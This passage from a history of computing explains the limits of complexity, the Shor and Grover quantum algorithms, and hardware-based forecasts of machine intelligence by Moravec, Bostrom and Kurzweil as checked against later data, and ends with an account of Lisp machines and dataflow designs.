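The same reasoning applies to the changes in components and organisation described earlier. Replacing vacuum tubes with transistors increases the number of steps per second, which the table already allows for. A thousand processors are at best a thousand times faster than one, so they raise the limit for a 2ⁿ task from 31 items to at most 41. A million processors raise it to at most 51. For 100 items, a billion processors each performing a billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years.

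A new machine organisation can still change a task's running time from one polynomial to another. If a different memory layout turned an n² task into an n task, a user with a million items would see a millionfold speedup, as much as forty years of doubling every two years. The extended thesis rules out only the jump from exponential to polynomial time, so it doesn't make such gains unlikely.

The thesis is also not a theorem. According to Shor, computer scientists came to believe it because every proposed counterexample failed. Some analogue machines, which compute with continuous physical quantities, seemed able to solve very hard problems in polynomial time. Their designs turned out to need parts machined to exponentially fine precision or an exponential amount of energy, both of which count as resources. Shor thought the question was still open even for classical physics, and he named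 turbulence as a good candidate for an exception. Most of the failed counterexamples relied on classical mechanics, but he pointed out that the universe follows quantum mechanics. Cobham had allowed for the role of physics in 1964, when he wrote that "the physical aspects of the computation process" were the main concern in defining efficiency.

### How amplitudes cancel

In a quantum computer, every possible string of bits has an amplitude, a number that can be positive or negative (or, in general, complex). Squaring an amplitude's size gives the probability of seeing that string when somebody reads the machine. Reading also destroys this combination of amplitudes and leaves only the string that appeared.

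Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel, which physicists call interference. Shor illustrates it with a single elementary step, which the table below reduces to one qubit. The step turns 0 into an equal combination of 0 and 1, and it turns 1 into the same combination with a minus sign on the 1.

| State before the step | Amplitude of 0 afterwards | Amplitude of 1 afterwards | Chance of reading 1 |
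|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 50% |
| 0 with amplitude 0.71, 1 with amplitude 0.71 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0% |
| 0 with amplitude 0.71, 1 with amplitude −0.71 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 100% |

If the machine chose between 0 and 1 by tossing a coin, the last two rows would also read 50 per cent, since each starting value leads to a 1 half the time. Probabilities are never negative, so a second route to a result can only make it more likely, but amplitudes can be negative and cancel each other, which can make the result impossible.

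A quantum computer can hold a combination of 2ⁿ strings in n qubits and apply a step to all of them together, but reading the qubits gives only one string. Without interference, that string would be as random as a guess, so the common description of a quantum computer as trying every answer at once is incomplete. An algorithm needs a sequence of steps that mostly cancels the amplitudes of the wrong answers. Designers can find such a sequence only when the problem has structure they can exploit.

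A classical computer can simulate all this by storing the amplitudes as ordinary numbers, but it needs up to 2ⁿ of them for n qubits. Doubling the memory therefore makes room for one more qubit, as in the 2ⁿ row of the speed-up table. This is why more transistors don't gradually turn a classical computer into a quantum one.

### Shor's factoring algorithm

A computer can multiply two 100-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product is very hard. Dividing the product by every candidate up to its square root takes ten times as long for every two digits added to the product. The running time of the number field sieve, the best classical method that Shor could cite, grows much more slowly, but still faster than any polynomial in n, the number of digits. Widely used codes depend on this difficulty.

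In 1994 Peter Shor presented a quantum method that turns factoring into the problem of finding how many terms a sequence runs before it repeats. To factor 33, for example, one picks another number, such as 5, and lists the remainders when its powers are divided by 33. They are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1 and then start again, so the period is 10. The power halfway through the period, 5⁵, has remainder 23, and subtracting 1 gives 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 33 is 11, which is a factor of 33. Some starting numbers fail, and the user then picks another.

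Finding the period is the only step that needs a quantum computer. For a number with hundreds of digits, the list of remainders could be too long for any classical machine to write out. Shor's algorithm puts a group of qubits into an equal combination of all the exponents up to some limit and computes the remainder for each. It then applies a Fourier transform, which brings out repeating patterns. The amplitudes of results that match the period add up, and the others largely cancel.

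With a period of 10 and 256 exponents, the reading will probably be close to a multiple of 25.6. If it is 77, the user can infer that the period is 10, because 77/256 is very close to 3/10. A reading of 51 would wrongly suggest a period of 5, because 51/256 is close to 2/10, which reduces to 1/5. A quick check would expose the error, and the user would run the algorithm again.

The number of quantum steps needed to factor a number grows only slightly faster than the square of its number of digits, with some polynomial work left for a classical computer. This new model of computation therefore moves factoring into the polynomial part of the table. No classical component or organisation had done this, and under the extended thesis, new parts and layouts cannot.

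Two gaps remain in that argument. When Shor wrote, nobody knew how to build a quantum computer, and he warned that larger ones would be harder to control. Nor has anyone proved that classical computers must be slow at factoring, although a fast classical method would surprise most specialists. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) note in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that a proof that quantum computers can solve more problems in polynomial time than classical ones would also settle a major open question about classical machines, which is whether they can solve in polynomial time every problem they can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

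### Grover's search and its limit

Quantum interference can exploit a repeating pattern in factoring, but many practical problems seem to have no such pattern. Their solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Theorists call the class of problems with quickly checkable solutions NP. It includes deciding whether a tour of n cities exists within a given length, since the distances on a proposed tour can be added up quickly. The best-known open problem in the field is whether every problem in NP can also be solved in polynomial time.

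The simplest search method is to try possibilities until one works. If there are a million and only one is right, a classical computer needs about 500,000 tries for an even chance of finding it. Lov Grover's *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (1996) gives a faster quantum method, which Bennett and colleagues explain. The quantum computer starts with all million possibilities at an equal amplitude of 1/1,000. It checks them all in superposition and flips the sign of the right one's amplitude, to −1/1,000. It then reflects every amplitude about the average, which is still almost 1/1,000. The wrong answers' amplitudes barely change, while the right one's moves from 2/1,000 below the average to 2/1,000 above it, or about 3/1,000.

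Each further round adds roughly 2/1,000 to the amplitude until it gets large. Probability is the square of amplitude, so ten times as many rounds gives about a hundred times the chance of success. The *Bibliographic guide to the foundations of quantum mechanics and quantum information* gives the number of rounds as π/4 times the square root of the number of possibilities, which is about 785 for a million possibilities.

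Bennett and colleagues also proved that no quantum method can do essentially better if it can only check candidates. Before the search, nobody knows where the answer is, so its amplitude must be tiny for most possible locations. A check affects only that tiny part of the state, so it leaves the machine in almost the same state as if the list contained no answer. With a million possibilities, each check can increase the difference by only about 2/1,000, so the machine needs a number of checks comparable to the square root of the number of possibilities.

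Grover's method reduces the 2ⁿ steps in the speed-up table to about 2^(n/2). If a quantum computer could perform its steps as fast as the million-step machine, it could handle about 63 items in an hour instead of 31, and each later doubling of speed would add two items instead of one. This is a large gain for a problem with 60 items, but the number of steps still grows exponentially.

The proof covers methods that treat the check as a black box. Bennett and colleagues stress that it does not rule out a fast quantum algorithm that uses the inner structure of a problem in NP, as Shor's algorithm does for factoring. The proof does show that quantum parallelism alone is not enough to make every search that defeats a classical computer feasible on a quantum one.

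### Limits of the argument

The boundary between polynomial and exponential growth is a rough guide to what people can compute. A method that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n steps is polynomial, but nobody could run it on even one item. An exponential method that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps needs only about a million steps for 20 million items, while an n² method needs 400 trillion. *Galactic Algorithms* (2010) uses its title as the name for methods that work extremely well in theory on enormous inputs but are never used. Cook defends the boundary on the grounds that the best methods for problems that arise naturally don't seem to have such extreme running times. His defence relies on past experience and concerns optimal methods, which programmers may not have.

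Constant factors are also what better hardware improves. A program that needs a thousand times more steps than is practical today will become practical after ten doublings in speed, though its complexity class will not change. Complexity theory is therefore a poor guide to when a polynomial task will become practical, and most of what people do with computers is polynomial.

The worst case may be rare, too. The simplex method, which companies use to plan production and shipping, takes exponential time on some inputs but is fast on the ones people usually encounter. In 1965 Edmonds listed the method's quality as an outstanding open question and warned that it would be "unfortunate for any rigid criterion to inhibit the practical development of algorithms". Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time method for the same problems in 1979. Programs that search for true-or-false values that satisfy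 a logical formula also solve many practical cases quickly, although every known method for the general problem takes exponential time in the worst case.

Users often don't need the best answer. Suppose a city wants to watch every street with as few cameras as possible, placed at junctions. No known method finds the minimum in polynomial time for every street map. But a planner can pick any unwatched street, put a camera at both ends, and repeat until every street is covered. The picked streets never share a junction, so any plan needs at least one camera for each. This method therefore uses at most twice the minimum. A hardness result for exact answers doesn't carry over to approximate ones, although not every hard problem has a fast method with such a guarantee.

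These limits matter most when people apply complexity theory to intelligence. Planning, scheduling and theorem proving include problems with no known polynomial method, but this does not show that faster classical computers will never be enough for machine intelligence, because people do all of these things without solving the general problems exactly. In chess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every known method of deciding whether White can force a win on an n-by-n board takes at least exponential time. To beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue only had to choose better moves than he did, and it did so without settling that question even for the ordinary board.

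A hardness theorem needs a precisely defined problem whose inputs can grow without limit, and a proof that covers every possible method. Nobody has defined intelligence in that form. No theorem shows that intelligence requires exponential time or a quantum computer, or that enough classical speed will produce it. Complexity theory gives no value for N, the computing power that machine intelligence would need, so anyone who wants to predict its arrival from the hardware curve has to estimate N some other way.

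## 1974 to 2011: dating machine intelligence from the hardware curve

Fifteen years before Moore published his projection, Alan Turing published a forecast of machine intelligence that specified a date and the hardware required. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing (1950) expected that in about fifty years people could program a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (about 125 megabytes) to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

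Turing thought machine intelligence would require only more storage, enough speed and a suitable program, not a new kind of computer. A digital computer can imitate any machine that moves between definite states, so engineers need not design a new machine for each task, except to gain speed.

The storage Turing predicted arrived on time. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007), an economist's survey of 253 calculating devices, reports that the median machine of 2000 to 2006 had about 16 billion bits of fast memory. A program that met his standard came about twenty-five years late and needs far more storage than he allowed. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators in five-minute games took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona.

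### Counting the brain's operations

Later forecasters replaced Turing's guess with a calculation. They estimated N in the formula t₀ + D × log₂(N / C₀) as the number of operations a second a computer would need to match a human brain. For C they usually took price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys after adjusting for inflation. They then extrapolated its past growth to find the year in which an affordable machine would reach N.

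In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He multiplies four figures.

| Quantity | Figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Edges or movements the retina detects in one image | 1 million | 10⁶ per image |
| Images per second | 10 | 10⁷ per second |
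| Computer instructions per detection | 100 | 10⁹ instructions per second |
| Size of the brain relative to the retina | 100,000 | 10¹⁴ instructions per second |

Computer makers of the time measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). In those units, the retina comes to 1,000 MIPS and the brain to 100 million MIPS.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that every cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as the same volume of retina. Comparing numbers of neurons instead would make N 10¹², because by Moravec's figures the retina has about 100 million and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The choice changes N by a factor of 100, which is 6.6 doublings, or about seven years if price-performance doubles every year and thirteen if it doubles every two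 years.

An N of 10¹⁴ allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for a very efficient program that reproduces what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Somebody would first have to find out what those groups do, as vision researchers had done for parts of the retina, so the hardware estimate depends on an assumption about software.

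Moravec checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position. When playing chess, Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he counted the close match as support for his figure. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If it had been one in 3,000, the same match would have supported a figure of 10¹⁶ instructions a second for the brain.

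### How Moravec's date moved

Moravec had been making such estimates for more than twenty years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how they changed.

| When he made it | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that went into weapons laboratories | In about twenty years |
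| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Between the last two estimates, the requirement rose from 10⁹ to 10¹¹ operations per second for each dollar, yet the date hardly moved. The hundredfold increase added fewer than seven doublings, which Moravec offset by assuming faster growth. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) reports that the doubling time had fallen from two years in the 1970s to one year in the late 1990s.

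The early dates depended on a government paying for a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme. When none did, Moravec decided AI would have to wait for cheap machines. He asked why anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when so many people were available for less. But he also noted that a robot's program, unlike a person's education, can be copied, so a company could train it once on a very large computer and then install it in thousands of small ones. That gave companies a reason to buy the expensive machine long before the same power was available for $1,000, and in the 2020s they did spend billions of dollars on computers for AI.

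### Faster machines or better ideas

According to Moravec, his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in many essays that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI. McCarthy thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and jokingly estimated that they would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, computers had already passed N in the 1970s, and the hardware curve can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

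Moravec answered with the history of AI hardware. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, because spending on each machine fell as fast as the price of computing power. A typical AI computer cost $10 million in the mid-1960s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. After 1990, the power available to each program began to double every year, and programs started to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

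The timing fits Moravec's explanation, though his examples also relied on new methods. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated in 1992, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It used hundreds of hours of recordings to learn to detect words. Faster hardware made that kind of learning practical, but researchers still had to devise the methods.

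McCarthy's claim is almost impossible to refute, because nobody can rule out an undiscovered intelligent program that would run on a 1970s mainframe. But nobody has found one in the fifty years since, and today's successful AI systems use far more computation than he thought necessary.

### Bostrom's range and Kurzweil's curve

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a range, with Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower end. For the upper end, he multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounds to 10¹⁷.

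The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Reaching 10¹⁴ from there takes about six doublings, and reaching 2.5 × 10¹⁷ takes about seventeen. Using doubling times of 12 and 18 months, Bostrom estimated that the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might wait up to ten years more for access to such a machine.

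He cautioned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. Past that point, a forecaster would have to consider physical limits, which don't determine when anyone will build the hardware. He estimated software progress separately, offering "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would need fifteen years to learn enough about how the brain learns.

Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) estimates the human brain's computing speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. In his list of dates, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023, though elsewhere in the essay he says around 2020.

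Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers by the speed that $1,000 bought, and found that the growth itself was speeding up. If C is the number of calculations per second for $1,000, his fitted curve is

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.

The table gives its values and the doubling times they imply.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
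| 1950 | About 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | About 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | About 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Under Moore's law, the doubling time stays constant. If the doubling time in Kurzweil's curve had stopped shrinking in 2000, the curve would have reached 2 × 10¹⁶ in about 2028. He also assumed that future machines would mostly do the calculations that neural networks need, which would cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary ones. He estimated that this assumption made his predicted date about six years earlier.

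Kurzweil derived the shape of the curve from a short model in which computing power V is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows at a rate proportional to V. Both therefore grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, as in the table.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Suppose that ideas get harder to find, so that V grows only as the square root of W. Then W grows at a rate proportional to its own square root, and V rises by the same amount each year. Kurzweil called his version conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. That fairly describes some periods in computing, but nothing in the model implies that it holds in all of them. The second assumption must eventually fail, since spending on computers can't outgrow the economy forever. Bostrom similarly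 expected research funding to level off at some point.

### Five technologies in a row

Kurzweil's best argument doesn't depend on the model. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he says that Moore's law was the fifth "paradigm", his term for a switching technology, to bring exponential growth to computing. The first four were electromechanical calculators, relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes), vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. He argues that when one levels off, a new one takes over and price-performance keeps rising. He expected chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

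This argument is serious because it addresses the usual objection to extending a trend. In 1950, an engineer who understood vacuum tubes thoroughly could have proved that they would never become as small or as cheap as computing later required, but would have been wrong to conclude that computers would stop improving. A forecaster who extended the price-performance trend did not need to know about the transistor to predict that improvement. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, similarly argues in a note on forecasting that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in twenty years than which architecture will supply it.

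Moravec also reports that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote many articles predicting the end of progress. They worried about heat, stray radiation and the wavelength of the light that printed the circuits. The industry solved each problem, often with methods that had gone unused in research laboratories for years.

Nordhaus's series provides a test, since it covers a longer period than Kurzweil's and five times as many machines. His statistical fit allows the trend in the cost of computing to change every ten years from 1945. The rates below are continuously compounded.

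| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The data support Kurzweil's central claim after 1945 but not before. From then on, computing got cheaper very quickly through vacuum tubes, transistors and chips, and the decline was well under way before Moore wrote. For 1910 to 1950, Kurzweil put the doubling time of price-performance at three years, which implies a gain of about 10,000 times, whereas Nordhaus's fitted trend gives about twelve times. Moravec credited mechanical and electromechanical calculators with a thousandfold increase in speed over hand calculation by 1940, but Nordhaus puts the increase at 10 to 100 times for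 the best prewar machines. Nordhaus says his early figures may contain large errors, but the errors would have to be enormous to close the gap.

If Nordhaus is right, steep growth began with electronics in the 1940s, and Kurzweil's record of successive technologies is reduced to two transitions, from tubes to transistors and from transistors to chips. Growth then slowed for three decades instead of accelerating smoothly, and was slowest between 1975 and 1985, just after the first microprocessors appeared.

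The handovers also happened differently from the way Kurzweil describes. In Nordhaus's sample, relay machines date from 1939 to 1944 and vacuum-tube machines from 1942 to 1961, so tubes came into use while relays were still new. Transistor machines start in 1956, overlapping with tubes. Engineers changed technologies because they had something better, whether or not the old one had reached its limits. This history supports only the claim that a better switch displaces a worse one. It doesn't show that a better switch will be ready when the current one reaches its limits. In passenger aircraft, jets replaced propellers and roughly doubled cruising speeds, but the supersonic airliner that was supposed to follow left service in 2003 without a successor.

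Moravec expected components that exploit the wave behaviour of electrons to start replacing silicon transistors within about a decade, and Kurzweil favoured carbon nanotube circuits as a successor. Neither has replaced the silicon transistor, although manufacturers now stack some memory circuits in layers, in line with Kurzweil's preference for three dimensions. Both men predicted the technology much less accurately than its price, which is consistent with Open Philanthropy's remark.

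Even a perfect record of successions would only describe components, and a new switch alone does not make a new kind of machine. The stored program was the biggest change of organisation in the sequence. It arrived at about the same time as vacuum tubes, but the tubes did not cause it, and earlier electronic machines such as the ENIAC worked without it. Kurzweil's list of further successors nevertheless puts quantum computing beside three-dimensional silicon, as if both were ways to get more calculations per second. A quantum computer could do fewer calculations per second than a pocket calculator and still factor a number that no classical computer can factor in practice.

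### Tuomi's objection to the data

Tuomi argued that Moore's law became popular partly because its users could reinterpret it freely and choose the data that suited them. One of his examples is Moore's 1975 speech. According to Tuomi, the memory chip at the end of Moore's graph stored 16,384 bits, but Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components and then did his calculations as if it had 64,000. Counting one component per bit gives fourteen doublings since 1959 instead of sixteen, and a doubling time of about 14 months instead of 12. At the faster rate, a chip would have about 2.4 times as many components after ten years, and about thirteen times as many after the thirty years that Moravec and Kurzweil wanted to cover.

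The curve also depends on which machines are chosen. Tuomi notes that when Moore redrew his line in 1979, as the limit of what technology could achieve, most of the Intel chips on the graph fell below it by a factor of between ten and a thousand. A curve through record-breaking machines can therefore be a poor guide to what an ordinary buyer gets. Kurzweil described his 49 machines as "famous", and famous machines may well be those that performed unusually well for their time.

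Nordhaus finds that from 1982 to 2001 computing power grew 18 per cent a year faster than Moore's law would indicate. Tuomi's conclusion that the common versions of Moore's law never fitted the record therefore goes too far for price-performance, if he means that progress was slower than people believed. The forecasters wrote during the fastest improvement on record and mistakenly treated its rate as normal, or in Kurzweil's case as one that could only increase.

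### How the hardware dates turned out

Bostrom's dates are the easiest to check. In October 2005 he recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, passing his lower figure within the period he had given. Japan's Fugaku passed the upper figure in 2020, also on time, with a score above 4 × 10¹⁷ on the standard test for ranking supercomputers. China's Tianhe-2 passed Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ on the same test in 2013, three years after his date.

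The forecasts for cheap computers fared differently. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimates that cheap hardware in 2017 performed between 0.3 and 30 billion floating-point operations a second per dollar. In the mid-1980s, Moravec estimated that human-level hardware would need one billion, which the better machines had already reached. His later estimate was 100 billion, about three times what the best machines achieved, and Kurzweil's was 20,000 billion, nearly 700 times what they achieved.

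AI Impacts also found that the price of computing power had recently fallen tenfold every ten to sixteen years, compared with every four years over the longer term. If the price kept falling at the recent rate from that of the best hardware in 2017, $1,000 would buy Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second between about 2023 and 2026, and Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ between about 2046 and 2063.

Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card for home computers in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1997 money. Its peak speed is about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations a second. If we ignore the rest of the computer and count each floating-point operation as one of Moravec's instructions, the card meets his 1998 forecast about five years early but falls short of Kurzweil's figure by a factor of about 200. Neural networks can sometimes use much less precise arithmetic, and for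 four-bit numbers Nvidia advertises about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is still only about a sixth of what Kurzweil expected.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | Met by 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | Before 2030 | Met in about 2025 |
| Bostrom, lower figure | 10¹⁴ in a supercomputer | 2004–2008 | Met in 2005 |
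| Bostrom, upper figure | 10¹⁷ in a supercomputer | 2015–2024 | Met by 2020 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer | 2010 | Met in 2013 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | About 2023 | Missed, by a factor of about 200 in 2025 |

This is a good record for forecasts made up to forty years ahead. Kurzweil's forecast missed partly because he used a larger N, but mostly because he assumed growth would keep speeding up when it was about to slow down.

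That slowdown also weakens his defence of the method. He argued that an error of several orders of magnitude in N would move the date by only a few years. If price-performance doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by only 3.3 years, but at the recent rate that AI Impacts gives, it moves the date by ten to sixteen years. The published values of N differ by far more than tenfold. Bostrom later calculated that simulating the whole brain in as much detail as the Blue Brain project, which IBM and a Swiss institute launched in 2005, would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200,000 times Moravec's figure.

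The price a forecaster allows for hardware matters as much. Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. AI Impacts values a person's work at $100 an hour and assumes that hardware lasts three years, which justifies paying about $2.6 million. The higher price lowers the required performance per dollar 2,600-fold, or by more than eleven doublings. On this basis, AI Impacts estimated in 2017 that there was a 30 per cent chance that hardware had already matched the brain at the cost of a human.

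### Hardware dates and intelligence dates

None of the three later forecasters equated the hardware date with the date of machine intelligence. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape slowly flooded by rising water. In 1998 the water had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess, and he expected it to take another half century to cover the peaks: locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) records that Kurzweil has repeatedly named 2029 as the year when AI will be able to do everything a human can, and 2045 for the "Singularity", when people merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold. Bostrom explained in 2008 that he had outlined only the case for superintelligence by 2033, which he considered less than 50 per cent likely. As of late 2026, none of these dates has arrived.

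The step from hardware to intelligence can already be tested against history. Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure for the brain in 2005, and in the same note Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Either 10¹⁴ operations a second was enough and somebody still had to write or train the program, or the estimate of N was wrong. A forecaster cannot determine which from the hardware curve alone.

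Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected to get the software mainly by copying the brain, using scanners and eventually blood-cell-sized robots that would travel through its capillaries. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he calls the software the more controversial part of his forecast.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed that part in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that human-level software requires a deep scientific understanding of how people think, and that such understanding doesn't grow exponentially. They said a "complexity brake" slows it, because the more researchers learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design must be far simpler than its finished wiring. He argued that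 the human genome, which contains that design, compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that the brain repeats the same structures many times.

The size of the genome does limit how complicated the inborn design can be. But it can't be used to estimate how long people will take to find a design that works, because a short answer can be very hard to discover. Shor's algorithm fits on a few pages, and nobody had it before 1994. However, Allen and Greaves assumed that engineers would have to understand thought before they could reproduce it. Engineers built the AI systems of the following decade without a theory of cognition or a scan of anyone's brain, by training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data.

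Bostrom had considered that route in 1998 and doubted it. The standard training method, backpropagation, adjusts each connection in a network according to how much it contributed to an error. He thought backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Researchers later used it to train networks with hundreds of billions of connections.

Training on that scale takes far more computation than running the finished program, but the brain estimates leave training out. An N of 10¹⁴ operations a second is the speed a machine needs to think as fast as a person once it has the right program. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy instead forecast the computation needed for training.

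## 1978 to 2000: rival machine designs against the improving microprocessor

John Backus led the IBM team that created Fortran, the most widely used programming language in science. He used his lecture for the Turing Award, computing's main prize, to attack the kind of machine that Fortran programs run on, and published it in 1978 as *Can Programming Be Liberated from the von Neumann Style?* He objected to what he named the von Neumann bottleneck, the channel between processor and memory, which carries only one word (a fixed-size group of bits) at a time. He complained that much of the traffic is information about where to find data rather than the useful data itself.

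Suppose a shop sells four items at $2, one at $5 and six at $3. A conventional program keeps a running total in one memory cell and its place in the list in another. For each item, it fetches the price and quantity, multiplies them, adds the result to the total and stores the new total. In the functional style that Backus proposed, the programmer describes the whole calculation as pairing the prices with the quantities, multiplying each pair and adding up the results. Both programs give $31. The functional one doesn't refer to memory cells or specify an order for the multiplications, so a suitable machine could do all three at once.

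Backus argued that programming languages and computer designs each discouraged change in the other. Programmers wrote in the conventional style because it suited the computers they had, and engineers had little reason to design computers for other styles because nobody was writing programs in them.

John McCarthy, who invented the programming language Lisp, objected in *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978) that functional programming doesn't solve the bottleneck by itself. He wrote that parallelism solves it, and that programmers can express parallelism in a sequential language too. He was right that a new language doesn't widen the channel between processor and memory. In *The Coming Revolution in Computing* (1983), Backus still called for a revolution in both programming and machine design, and complained that engineers made poor use of chips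 with many transistors. According to *John Backus's Turing Award Lecture*, a Tufts University page, his message has lasted better than his technical proposals.

By then several groups were building machines that departed from the standard design.

### Lisp machines

Many AI researchers of the 1970s programmed in Lisp, which stores everything, including the program itself, as lists. Each link in a list holds two addresses, one for an item and one for the rest of the list. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues explain in *Symbolics, Inc* that this worked badly on the PDP-10, a computer that many users shared, because the machine packed both addresses into one 36-bit word. That left 18 bits for each address, so a program could reach only 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) words of memory.

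Thomas Knight and his colleagues at MIT designed a single-user computer with instructions that matched the operations of Lisp programs. In Knight's 1979 thesis, a factorial program took 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on the new machine. Commercial Lisp machines also tagged each word with its data type, which let the hardware check types as it ran a program. These machines had a new organisation and instruction set but still ran stored programs.

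Former members of MIT's AI laboratory helped found Symbolics in 1980, and it became the best-known manufacturer. Early machines cost up to about $150,000, and all the manufacturers together had sold perhaps 7,000 by 1988. Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988, and the company filed for bankruptcy a few years later.

In *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Symbolics co-founder Dan Weinreb describes what went wrong at the company. Companies such as Sun started selling workstations, which, like Symbolics machines, were computers for one person, but used standard processors from large chipmakers. Those processors kept getting faster and cheaper, and Symbolics struggled to match them with its own designs. Programmers also found ways to run Lisp on standard processors that were "good enough for most purposes". Symbolics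 gave up competing with the chipmakers and built a plug-in board around a standard processor from the computer company DEC.

### Dataflow machines and the Connection Machine

In a dataflow machine, each instruction executes as soon as it has all its inputs, then sends its result to the instructions that need it. The machine has no counter to determine which instruction comes next. In the shop example, all three multiplications can start together, and the additions follow as the results arrive.

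Jack Dennis and his colleagues at MIT developed early dataflow designs in the 1970s, and a group at the University of Manchester had a machine running in 1981. These projects showed that hardware could identify operations to run in parallel without the programmer specifying when each should run. This required extra bookkeeping, because for every operation with two inputs, the machine had to store whichever arrived first and match it with the other later.

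No general-purpose dataflow computer succeeded commercially, but makers of standard processors used the same principle on a smaller scale. Intel's Pentium Pro (1995) looked ahead through a few dozen instructions and executed those whose inputs were ready. It then recorded the results in the original order, so customers could keep using their existing programs.

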